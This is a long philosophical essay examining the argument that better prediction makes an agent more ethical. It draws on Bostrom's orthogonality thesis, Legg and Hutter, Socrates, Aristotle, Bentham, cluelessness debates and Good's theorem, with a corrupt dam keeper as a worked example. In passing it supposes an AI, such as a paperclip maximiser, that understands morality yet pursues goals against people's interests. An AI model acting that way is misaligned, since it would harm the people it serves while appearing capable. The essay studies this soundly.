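# Does Intelligence Alone Make an Agent Ethical?

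## What does the argument say, and what do its terms mean?

According to one argument, intelligence alone makes an agent ethical. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of goals, whether a person or an AI system. On this view, acting ethically means choosing the action with the best outcomes, and intelligence is largely the ability to predict outcomes, so a sufficiently intelligent agent would act ethically. The main objection is that an agent can know exactly what each choice will lead to and still want the wrong outcome.

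The argument draws on a common intuition, which the philosopher Leonard Dung describes in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, that a smarter person should be better at reasoning and learning in general, and so presumably at moral reasoning and moral learning too. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. Similar anecdotes can also count against this intuition. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* opens with scientists and mathematicians as the stereotype of high intelligence, and observes that their ethics have been "all over the map".

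### The argument in steps

1. Acting ethically is choosing the action with the best outcomes for everyone affected.
2. An agent that predicts better identifies that action more often.
3. An agent that identifies that action takes it.
4. Therefore, an agent that predicts better acts more ethically.

People who make the argument usually state the first two premises and leave out the third. The conclusion does not follow without it, because the first two premises establish only that a better predictor more often *knows* which action is ethical. An early version of the third premise is Socrates' claim, in Plato's *Protagoras*, that no one does wrong knowingly.

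### Intelligence

The second premise requires a narrow sense of "intelligence". In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses the word to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A good planner can plan for any goal, so by this definition a skilled organiser of famine relief and a skilled fraudster may be equally intelligent.

Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" here because some philosophers give it a broader meaning. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain normally, but is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that. The man could still reason flawlessly about how best to satisfy this preference,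 and that is enough to make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave a similar idea mathematical form. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. Their simplest example is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two 50-cent coins, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the rounds. If they are heavily biased, a player who learns from the results will notice and change the guess.

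For an agent π in an environment μ, let V(π, μ) be the total reward that the agent can expect to collect. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is a weighted sum of this quantity over all the environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment μ. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does extremely well in one rather complex environment and badly nearly everywhere else, so its score is very low.

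The weighting rests on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that appeal but welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in decisions. The dispute is over how much each environment should count. However it is settled, the formula, like Bostrom's definition, puts no condition on the content of the goals. In Legg and Hutter's model, the goal is set by the rule that generates the reward, which is part of the environment. The sum includes every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1, and some of those environments will reward kindness while others reward cruelty. An agent that refused to collect reward in the environments that reward cruelty would get a lower score.

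Legg and Hutter also explain why intelligence makes an agent succeed more often but not always. They imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets each note only by answering yes. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player has settled on yes, but in the thirteenth the questioner will shoot a player who says it. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew. The second premise must likewise be read as a claim about how better predictors do on average, because they can still do harm through bad luck.

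Some authors want "intelligence" to cover more than this. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the standard case for existential risk from AI uses the word in two senses, an instrumental one (skill at reaching whatever goals an agent has) and a general one that includes the ability to ask whether those goals make sense. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the case still holds when the two senses are separated. David Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, includes a "God-like" capacity to take the perspective of others in the kind of superintelligence that he argues would be benevolent, though he grants that a malevolent God is not an obviously incoherent idea.

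Defining "intelligence" broadly is legitimate, but it builds part of what needed proof into the word's meaning. Evidence that a system predicts well is then no longer evidence that it is intelligent in the required sense. People can also switch between the two senses without noticing. The essay *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes people who accept that intelligence is about achieving goals and then discuss the wisdom needed to judge between goals. Alessandro Morari's *Intelligence Entails Ethics* counts the prediction-based definition as support, arguing that a system that predicts the world well must be building an internal representation of it. That may be so, but having a representation of the world does not amount to having a preference about it.

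### Goals and utilities

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it serves a further goal, as most people want money for what it buys. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, describes how an agent learns instrumental goals, using Bostrom's example of a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine might start mining for raw materials, then keep that goal if it helps or drop it and try something else if it doesn't. The final goal is the standard for all such tests. It is therefore easy to see how better prediction improves an agent's instrumental goals, but much harder to see what a final goal could be tested against.

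Decision theorists represent an agent's preferences with a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how strongly the agent prefers it. Probabilities enter separately. P(outcome given *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes action *a*. The expected utility of the action is the average of the utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(outcome given *a*) × U(outcome)

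The rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with the choice of whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. Suppose two walkers trust the same forecast, which gives a 0.6 probability of rain, but have different utilities.

| | Utility if it rains (0.6) | Utility if it stays dry (0.4) | Expected utility |
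|---|---|---|---|
| First walker takes umbrella | 5 | 5 | **5** |
| First walker leaves umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Second walker takes umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second walker leaves umbrella | 2 | 8 | **4.4** |

The first walker should take the umbrella and the second should leave it, though neither is mistaken about the weather. Both rank the outcomes in the same order: dry with free hands, then dry with an umbrella to carry, then wet. They differ only in how much they mind getting wet compared with carrying an umbrella. Given their utilities, the first should take the umbrella whenever the probability of rain is above one half, and the second only when it is above two thirds. A better forecast would give both a more accurate probability to compare with their thresholds, but it wouldn't change the thresholds, which depend entirely on the utilities.

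The theory doesn't require utilities to be selfish or unselfish. The same formula applies whether a person prefers to give money to charity or spend it on expensive dinners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the theory a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which values are appropriate.

The formula also lets us state the gap in the argument exactly. Most decision theorists today use "utility" for what an agent prefers, while the philosopher John Broome uses it for how good an outcome objectively is. Here U stands for utility in the first sense and W for utility in the second, measured as how good an outcome is for everyone affected. By the first premise, the ethical action is the one that maximises the sum of P × W. An agent that follows the expected-utility rule takes the action that maximises the sum of P × U. Better prediction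 improves P, which appears in both sums. The third premise holds only if the same action maximises both sums, which requires the agent's U to agree closely enough with W. Intelligence, on either of the definitions above, is no evidence of that agreement.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Nine years before *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2003) separated the two things that the third premise combines. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. To the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit, Bostrom wrote, a superintelligence could do it better than people can. If moral questions have correct answers that can be reached by reasoning and weighing evidence, it would reach them more reliably. It would also be better at predicting the results of policies.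 Bostrom suggested that people unsure how to evaluate an outcome could ask the machine to estimate what they would have concluded after very long and careful thought.

Bostrom here comes close to granting the second premise in full. Yet he went on to argue that the choice of the machine's top-level goal was "of the utmost importance" and would fall to its designers. They might give it a philanthropic goal, make it serve only themselves, or mistakenly produce a machine that turns the earth into paperclip factories. Its skill at moral thinking would not correct the mistake, because an agent applies its skills to the goals it has.

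To illustrate the distinction, Dung says such a machine might give the best answers anyone has ever given to the question "What ought I to do?" and write excellent papers on ethics, yet have no motive to act on any of this. An amoralist is someone who understands morality well but is wholly unmoved by it, and Dung suggests psychopaths as possible real cases. Philosophers disagree about whether an amoralist's moral judgements are sincere. Motivational internalists say they are not, because they hold that sincerely judging an act right necessarily gives some motivation to do it.

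People without philosophical training tend to partly conflate moral judgement with moral motivation. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, reports nine preregistered studies with a total of 3,895 participants. In one, 362 people read about a scientific breakthrough that dramatically increased the intelligence of either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. The instructions told them to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had. Participants rated the agent before and after the increase on moral competence, which included its ability to predict when its actions might have morally good or bad outcomes, and on moral motivation, such as its concern to avoid harm.

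Ratings of competence rose by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale, which was a reasonable response to the description. Ratings of motivation rose by less, about one standard deviation for the AI and about half of one for Tom, but the description gave no grounds for that increase. So many people seem to supply the third premise themselves, which may be why the argument sounds complete without it.

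### Three readings of the conclusion

"Better predictors act more ethically" can mean that intelligence *guarantees* ethical conduct, that it makes ethical conduct *likely*, or that it *improves* the conduct of agents that already care about others. People who argue about this conclusion often interpret it differently.

The guarantee covers every possible agent, so one possible counterexample defeats it. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's candidate, a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, directly contradicts the guarantee. The first question about this reading is therefore whether a highly intelligent agent can have any goal. A defender of the third premise can reply that such an agent would discover moral truths and find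 them motivating, or that it would replace its bad goals with better ones.

The claim that intelligence makes an agent likely to be ethical can be true even if the orthogonality thesis is also true. As Bostrom states it, the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle, and a possible combination can still be rare. Dung reads the philosopher Peter Railton as arguing for something like this likelihood claim. On that reading, if agents learn to respond to moral features of the world much as they learn everything else, highly intelligent systems would tend to acquire moral abilities by default. Petersen likewise argues only that an ethical superintelligence is more probable than Bostrom allows. Evidence about actual agents is relevant to whether intelligence makes ethics likely in a way it could not be to whether intelligence guarantees it. Such evidence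 includes whether more intelligent people are more ethical, whether AI models behave better as they become more capable, and whether foresight and an understanding of others lead to cooperation, which could produce decent conduct even in agents with no benevolence.

The third reading is the most modest. Suppose a parent packing a child's bag wants the child to stay dry. With a better forecast, the parent will pack the umbrella on the right days more often. The forecast will make no difference to a parent who does not care whether the child gets wet. For the caring parent, the third premise is close to true by assumption, leaving aside weakness of will, in which people act against their own judgement. The second premise remains open, in particular how much a decision changes with better prediction once the goals are fixed. All three readings also depend on the first premise. If some acts are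 wrong however well they turn out, then ethics is not a matter of predicting outcomes, and even a benevolent agent with perfect foresight could do wrong.

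## Is ethics a matter of predicting outcomes?

The first premise makes ethics a matter of outcomes, and the second makes finding the best outcome a matter of prediction. Socrates defends an early version of both in Plato's *Protagoras*, where he argues that people do wrong only because they misjudge how good or bad the results of their actions will be.

### Socrates and the art of measurement

Socrates tries to show that it makes no sense to say a man can know what is best and still do something else because pleasure, fear or passion overcomes him. He says most people believe this happens.

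Socrates first argues that people condemn gluttony and drunkenness because of the disease and poverty that come later, not because of the enjoyment itself. In the same way, they call surgery and military service good despite the pain, because of what these lead to. He concludes that their only standard is pleasure and pain, counted over the long run. Protagoras at first refuses to equate the good with the pleasant, but he cannot name any other standard that people use.

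If "good" just means "pleasant", Socrates can swap the words. "He did evil because pleasure overcame him" becomes "he did evil because good overcame him", which sounds absurd. It can only mean that the man accepted a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good. Socrates explains this mistake by comparing it to eyesight, since pleasures and pains, like objects, look larger when they are near. Suppose an evening's drinking brings 5 units of pleasure and the hangover 8 units of pain, but from the bar the hangover looks like only 3. The drinker stays because 5 is more than 3, but he would have gone home if he had seen the hangover at its true size.

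An "art of measurement" would correct these appearances. Plato has Socrates conclude that yielding to pleasure is simply ignorance, and that no one willingly pursues what he thinks is evil.

The argument assumes that the good is pleasure and that people always choose what looks best to them. If both are true, better measurement does lead to better choices. But these assumptions settle in advance that the agent's final goal is its own good. In Socrates' examples, the person who overindulges is the one who suffers disease and poverty. His list of the good results that can justify pain even includes "dominion over others". A thief who is certain never to be caught could measure his own pleasures and pains perfectly and still steal.

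Socrates connects pleasure to virtue by getting his listeners to agree that all actions aimed at a pleasant and painless life are honourable. That would be true if wronging others always did the wrongdoer more harm than good, and Plato argues at length in the *Republic* that injustice harms the unjust person's own soul. Without some such claim, the argument supports benevolence only if the agent also cares about other people's pleasure and pain.

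### Aristotle on weakness of will

In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle rejects even the self-interested version of the argument because it "plainly contradicts the observed facts". He distinguishes the self-indulgent person, who thinks he should always pursue the pleasure in front of him, from the weak-willed person, who pursues it even though he thinks he shouldn't.

Aristotle explains how someone can act against what he knows by distinguishing different ways of knowing. A man who is asleep, mad or drunk has knowledge in a sense but cannot use it, and strong passions put people in a similar condition. A drunk can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles without grasping them, and a weak-willed person may say "I shouldn't be doing this" much as an actor speaks his lines.

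Aristotle also describes where the reasoning goes wrong. A man has a rule against tasting certain things, but he also believes that everything sweet is pleasant, and he notices that the thing in front of him is sweet. His appetite leads him to act on the belief about pleasure, so he eats it, failing to apply the rule even though he never rejected it.

Aristotle admits that this partly vindicates Socrates, because passion overpowers only the person's perception of the particular case, not knowledge in the full sense. But they disagree about what a man who drinks too much lacks. Socrates thinks he needs a better estimate of the hangover, while Aristotle thinks he may already have one. One of the puzzles Aristotle collects is how anyone could persuade a man who already believes he is acting badly. He quotes a proverb: "when water chokes, what is one to wash it down with?" A more accurate forecast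 would likewise give the drinker more of what has already failed to stop him.

This objection applies mainly to people. An agent without appetites might always do what it judges best, but it could still judge only by what is good for itself.

### Bentham's calculus

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham kept Socrates' standard but applied it to everyone. Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) opens with the claim that pain and pleasure both determine what people do and show what they ought to do. Bentham then lists what makes a pleasure or pain count for more or less:

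- its intensity and duration
- its certainty, and how soon it will come
- its "fecundity", the chance that more of the same kind will follow
- its "purity", the chance that the opposite kind will *not* follow
- its "extent", the number of people it affects

Bentham judges an act by adding up the pleasures and pains it would bring each person affected, then combining the results. Suppose a loud party brings its host 8 units of pleasure, after subtracting the hangover, and causes each of five neighbours 3 units of pain from lost sleep and irritation. Socrates' drinker would hold the party because he counts only his own 8 units, but Bentham's total is 8 − 15 = −7, so the host should not hold it.

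In Bentham's calculus, certainty, fecundity and purity are all forecasts, and even intensity has to be estimated in advance, so a better predictor would fill in the numbers more accurately. Bentham didn't expect anyone to do the full calculation before every moral judgement, but he thought judgements would become more exact the closer they came to it.

Predicting pleasures and pains doesn't settle how to add them up, however. Bentham thinks a pleasure's nearness in time affects its value, whereas Socrates thinks it only distorts our judgment of that value, as distance distorts how large things look. Two people could agree on when every pleasure would arrive and still disagree about whether the timing matters. And if the host's own pleasure and pain determine what he does, he will hold the party even after working out that the total is −7. Bentham was writing for legislators, who can use pleasure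 and pain to influence what people do. A fine that caused the host 9 units of pain would stop the party without making him any more benevolent.

### What a better-informed person would want

Bentham's method assumes that only pleasure matters in itself. Other theories leave open what matters, and define what is good or right as what someone would want or approve of if they knew enough. In ideal-observer theories, the judge is an impartial observer who knows all the facts. In ideal-adviser theories, such as those of Peter Railton and the economist John Harsanyi, the judge is a better-informed version of the person concerned.

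The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed a related theory, which Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* explains with an example. A friend asks you for orange juice, but the refrigerator has only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew. Yudkowsky proposes that "right" refers to the result of extending a person's own way of deciding much further in this manner, by imagining that they know more facts, have considered more arguments, and understand themselves better. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations, and someone who campaigns against green shoes might stop on discovering that their real motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them.

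In these theories, unlike in Bentham's calculus, information can change what a person wants as well as how they pursue it. This makes the theories attractive to a defender of the argument. If the right act is the one a fully informed person would favour, a good enough predictor could work out what that person would favour.

But these theories rely on more than full information. The ideal observer is impartial by definition, and knowing all the facts would not by itself make anyone impartial. Extrapolated volition starts from the values a person already has, so people who start with different values might still differ once fully informed. Arbital also says that a machine built to maximise paperclips could know what is right in this sense and ignore it without any error in reasoning. So Yudkowsky's theory fits the second premise well but contradicts the third.

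### Where better forecasts would help

Even so, ignorance leads well-meaning people to do a great deal of harm. From the 1940s until the late 1980s, many doctors and childcare books told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, partly for fear that babies on their backs would choke on vomit. Sleeping on the front raises the risk of sudden infant death, and deaths fell sharply in many countries after health authorities reversed the advice. The doctors wanted the babies to live, but they gave bad advice because they didn't know the risk, and being kinder would not have changed it.

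Many moral disputes also depend on forecasts. Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, discusses the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. Its supporters point to the children whose lives the nets save. Some people refuse to help reduce child mortality because they think there are "too many people anyway". Both sides may want to prevent suffering, even though the objection sounds callous. They may disagree about how saving children affects later birth rates and whether a larger population would lead to shortages or to faster economic growth. Reliable forecasts might persuade one side to join the other.

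Cases like these support the third reading of the conclusion, that intelligence *improves* the conduct of agents who already care about others. They also suggest that people often mistake a factual disagreement for a moral one, but they don't show that all moral disagreements are factual. Even if both sides of the bed-net dispute agreed on the future population, they could still disagree about whether an extra happy life makes the world better.

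### From forecasts to rankings

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality slide from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be, without explaining the step. A forecast is a statement about what is or will be. "The party will keep five neighbours awake" doesn't entail "the host ought to cancel it" without a further premise, such as "the neighbours' sleep matters". Adding more forecasts doesn't help, because none of them says which outcome is better. (Hume's separate claim that reason alone cannot motivate anyone bears on the third premise.)

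Aristotle made a similar point about skill in action. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes "cleverness" as the ability to hit whatever target we set ourselves. It deserves praise if the target is noble and is merely ruthless if the target is bad. He adds that no one can have practical wisdom without being good. Practical wisdom in his sense therefore includes good aims, unlike intelligence in Bostrom's sense.

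A defender can reply that the first premise supplies the missing "ought" by telling the agent to choose the best outcome for everyone affected. But people who accept that premise can still disagree about which outcome is best. Suppose a hospital has four doses of a drug. Ada will die today without all four, but would live another 12 years with them. Four other patients are in no danger today, but each would live 5 years longer with one dose. Two of these four patients come from abroad. All the doctors accept these forecasts.

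| How a doctor counts the years gained | Treat Ada | Treat the other four | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 12 | 20 | The other four |
| Ada's years count double, because she is worst off | 24 | 20 | Ada |
| Only local patients' years count | 12 | 10 | Ada |

The doctor who counts every year equally and the one who gives priority to the worst off disagree about distribution, though both count everyone. The doctor who leaves out foreign patients disagrees with both about whose welfare counts. A better forecast could still lead all three to the same choice. If Ada turned out to have 22 years to gain, they would all treat her, and if she had only 9, they would all treat the others. But if the true figure is anywhere between 10 and 20 years, the first two doctors will disagree even if they know it exactly.

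Another doctor might refuse to compare the totals. Suppose Ada bought the doses before she fell ill. This doctor thinks the hospital may not take them from her, even to give others 20 years of life. On this view, her rights limit what anyone may do to bring about a good outcome, so the first premise is false.

Defenders of the first premise can reply to each doctor. They can count benefits to the worst off more heavily when they measure how good an outcome is, say that leaving out foreign patients is a moral mistake, and treat the violation of a right as a bad outcome in itself. But the last reply doesn't capture what the doctor who defends Ada's rights believes. If a violation were just one more bad outcome, the hospital should seize Ada's doses whenever doing so would prevent two similar violations elsewhere, and that doctor would still refuse. All three replies also rely on moral judgements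 about what to count and how much, and the forecasts don't supply those judgements.

One could also try to connect prediction to ethics by identifying "right" with some fact, as Yudkowsky's theory does. Arbital compares rightness to the number of apples on a table, which people can miscount but cannot change by taking a pill that alters their beliefs. If the identification is correct, enough facts settle what is right, but defending it requires weighing moral intuitions and arguments. Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, can likewise say that a reasoner might discover the correct ranking of outcomes. To do so, the reasoner would have to learn something about value in addition to predicting what will happen.

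### Effects that nobody can foresee

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank outcomes, a predictor would still face the problem that the effects of an action never stop. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a page on Utilitarianism.net, gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who, many centuries ago, saved the life of a pregnant woman who turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

The philosopher James Lenman used this problem to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) summarize his 2000 paper. Many actions affect which people will later exist, and those people's actions have their own effects, without end. The foreseeable consequences are therefore "a drop in the ocean". If rightness depends on all the actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether an act was right,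 and we could not tell that Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust was wrong. Lenman concluded that consequentialism is false because we plainly can tell that this decision was wrong.

Greaves argues that the distant effects of an action don't fade. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, who delay others in turn. Some of these people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which child they conceive. Everything that child does is then partly a result of the help.

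The good and bad effects won't cancel out either. If each later effect is equally likely to be good or bad, their net size tends to grow with the square root of their number. With 10,000 independent effects, each as large as the original good deed, the average imbalance is about 80 times the size of that deed. Greaves accepts that we can therefore never be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

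The second premise is hard to defend if "the best action" means the one that actually turns out best, because even someone who could predict twice as far ahead as anyone else would miss nearly everything that matters. But Greaves argues that expected value can still guide us. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might *not* helping her, and we have no reason to think one more likely than the other. These possibilities therefore cancel out when we calculate expected value, even though the actual effects won't. That leaves the effects we can foresee, which a better predictor can estimate more accurately.

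Lenman objects that this reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when the evidence favours no possibility over another. The principle leads to contradictions when applied without restriction. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour could give "red" a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or a much smaller probability, because red is one of many possible colours. Greaves replies that these contradictions show only that the principle needs limits. Everyone relies on it to judge how likely an unfamiliar coin is to land heads, and medical statistics often start from similar assumptions. The principle looks equally safe in the old lady's case, where each story about helping her has an exact counterpart about not helping her.

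Greaves finds a harder problem, which she calls "complex cluelessness", in cases like the bed nets. The arguments that population growth will do harm rest on different evidence from the arguments that it will do good, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other, so treating the two conclusions as equally likely would be arbitrary. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes.

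Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) give a numerical version of the case in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. A donor can either buy bed nets, which will save a child's life, or grant a critically ill child's wish. Saving the life is worth 10 and granting the wish is worth 1. The effect on future generations is worth −100 if the world runs out of resources and +50 if it doesn't. The probability of running out is 0.3 if the donor grants the wish, but anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor buys nets, because the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure. The wish therefore has an expected value of 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. By the same calculation, the expected value of the nets ranges from −60 to 15, so the donor cannot say which option is better.

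Better prediction could resolve this case. The nets are the better choice if the probability of running out is below 0.36, and the wish is better if the probability is above that. A forecaster who could narrow the range to one side of 0.36 would know which to choose. Complex cluelessness therefore does not refute the second premise in cases where better evidence or reasoning can narrow the range. In other cases, a more intelligent agent will be as unable to choose as anyone else.

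In one version of Kollin and colleagues' proposal, such an agent sets aside everyone for whom it cannot tell which option is better and chooses what is best for the rest. If the donor sets future generations aside, the nets are better by 10 to 1. The proposal has technical drawbacks, since it can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. It also departs from the first premise, because the donor is no longer choosing the best outcome for everyone affected.

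## What does better prediction change in a decision?

A forecast affects a decision by changing the agent's probabilities. Suppose a dam keeper has to decide whether to sound an alarm, and the probability of a flood is 0.3. If the alarm sounds, the town loses 20 because people leave their homes whether or not there is a flood, but the alarm prevents all other losses. If there is a flood without an alarm, the town loses 100.

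A loyal keeper wants to keep the town's loss as low as possible. The expected loss is 20 from sounding the alarm and 0.3 × 100 = 30 from staying silent, so without a forecast this keeper always sounds the alarm. With a perfect forecast, the keeper sounds it only before floods, and the expected loss falls to 0.3 × 20 = 6.

Real forecasts are usually somewhere in between. Suppose one is right 80% of the time, both on nights when a flood is coming and on nights when it isn't. Bayes's rule gives the probability of a flood after a forecast of one:

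P(flood given forecast) = P(forecast given flood) × P(flood) ÷ P(forecast) = 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The 0.38 is the overall probability of a flood forecast, which is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7. By the same rule, a forecast of a dry night lowers the probability of a flood to about 0.10. The loyal keeper should sound the alarm whenever the probability of a flood is above 0.2, because 100 times the probability then exceeds 20. So the keeper now follows the forecast, and the expected loss is 13.6.

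The town's losses of 20 and 100 appear nowhere in Bayes's rule. They enter only afterwards, when the keeper combines them with the new probabilities to compare the two actions. In the notation of expected utility, the forecast has changed P and left U as it was. (A person who gives up revenge after learning what it leads to may seem to be an exception. Either they already disliked those results, in which case only P has changed, or U itself has changed, and Bayes's rule doesn't describe how.)

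### Free information never hurts, by the agent's own standard

The loyal keeper's expected loss fell with each better forecast, which reflects a general result. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

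The three-step proof uses g(*a*, *e*), which is the expected utility of action *a* after forecast *e*, multiplied by the probability of receiving that forecast.

1. Let *b* be the action that the agent would choose without a forecast. Its expected utility is the sum of g(*b*, *e*) over all the possible forecasts.
2. After any forecast *e*, the agent chooses the action with the highest g(*a*, *e*). This is at least g(*b*, *e*), because *b* is still available.
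3. Adding up over all the forecasts gives Σ max g(*a*, *e*) ≥ Σ g(*b*, *e*). The left side is the expected utility of looking at the forecast before choosing, and the right side is that of choosing without it.

The two sides are equal if *b* remains a best choice whatever the forecast. A forecast that was right only 52% of the time would move the probability of a flood to 0.32 or 0.28. The loyal keeper would sound the alarm either way, so this forecast would be worthless. If some possible forecast makes another action strictly better than *b*, the agent gains on average.

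The gain is only an average, because true information can lead to a worse outcome. Pettigrew (2024) gives an example in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. Someone deciding whether to go outside thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so the person stays in. If they learn that it isn't raining, the expected value of going out rises to 10, so they go. If it turns out to be windy, they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got without the information. But before they know the weather, finding out whether it is raining has an expected value of 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 8 ≈ 9.3, compared with 8 for not finding out.

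The proof also needs assumptions that Skyrms makes explicit in *The Value of Knowledge*. The observation must not alter what the agent is trying to find out about. For example, in an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The information also must not spoil the outcome. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but only without knowing who the villain is.

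The agent must also expect to reason well and to act on the result. Skyrms imagines a "compulsive loser" who updates correctly on the evidence and then picks the worst option. Aristotle's weak-willed drinker has a milder form of the same problem. The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the news of performing them would be. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expects you to leave behind $1,000 that you can see in another box. A follower of evidential decision theory would refuse a look inside the closed box, because they would then take both boxes whatever they saw, and being someone who does that is evidence that the closed box is empty.

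### The corrupt keeper

Step 2 of the proof depends on the agent choosing whatever is best according to U. It would fail if the agent chose by U but we measured the result by W, the value of the outcome for everyone affected.

Suppose a corrupt keeper takes over the dam. This keeper earns 16 for each alarm and 50 from each unwarned flood, perhaps through a share in a building firm, and cares about nothing else. Without a forecast, sounding the alarm brings in 16, while staying silent brings in 0.3 × 50 = 15 on average. So the corrupt keeper sounds the alarm every time, as the loyal keeper does, and the town loses 20.

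With a perfect forecast, the corrupt keeper stays silent before floods, earning 50 instead of 16, and sounds the alarm on dry nights, earning 16 instead of nothing. The keeper's expected income rises from 16 to 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 16 = 26.2. The town's expected loss rises from 20 to 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44.

| Forecast | Town's loss under loyal keeper | Town's loss under corrupt keeper | Corrupt keeper's income |
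|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Right 80% of the time | 13.6 | 36.4 | 21.9 |
| Perfect | 6 | 44 | 26.2 |

Good's theorem applies to both keepers, so each does better by their own standard as the forecast improves, but it implies nothing about how the town does. The corrupt keeper sounds the alarm only when the probability of a flood is below 0.32, and the loyal keeper only when it is above 0.2. With no forecast, the probability falls between those two figures, so both sound the alarm and an observer could not tell them apart. A good forecast moves the probability out of that range, and the keepers then do opposite things.

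The corrupt keeper's interests are almost the reverse of the town's. When the disagreement is milder, a forecast can help or harm the town. A reluctant keeper shares the town's concerns but hates the complaints that follow an alarm, and so counts each alarm as a loss of 28 instead of 20. This keeper stays silent when the probability of a flood is below 0.28. With a forecast that is right 80% of the time or more, the reluctant keeper makes the same decisions as the loyal one, and the town gains. But a forecast that is right 55% of the time lowers the probability of a flood only to 0.26 when it predicts a dry night. The reluctant keeper then stays silent when the loyal keeper would still sound the alarm, so the town's expected loss rises from 20 to 23.1.

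*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that it is rational to hand *every* decision to a better-informed agent only if its values are almost identical to one's own. Handing over particular kinds of decision can be rational even with moderate disagreement, if the agent's better information brings enough gain. The town could reasonably let the reluctant keeper decide after buying a good forecasting system, but not after buying a poor one.

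Keeping the final decision wouldn't fully protect the town either. Green's *Statistical Decision Theory Requiring Incentives for Information Transfer* analyses cases in which one agent observes something and reports it to another, who decides. If their utilities differ, the observer may not report accurately, and better information can leave the decision-maker worse off. A mayor who got forecasts from the corrupt keeper would have reason to ignore them and sound the alarm every night.

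Good's theorem strongly supports the third reading of the argument, that intelligence improves the conduct of agents who already care about others. If U matches W, a better forecast can only help on average. The corrupt keeper is a counterexample to the reading that intelligence guarantees ethical conduct, unless being a good forecaster would change what the keeper wants.

### Prediction and steering

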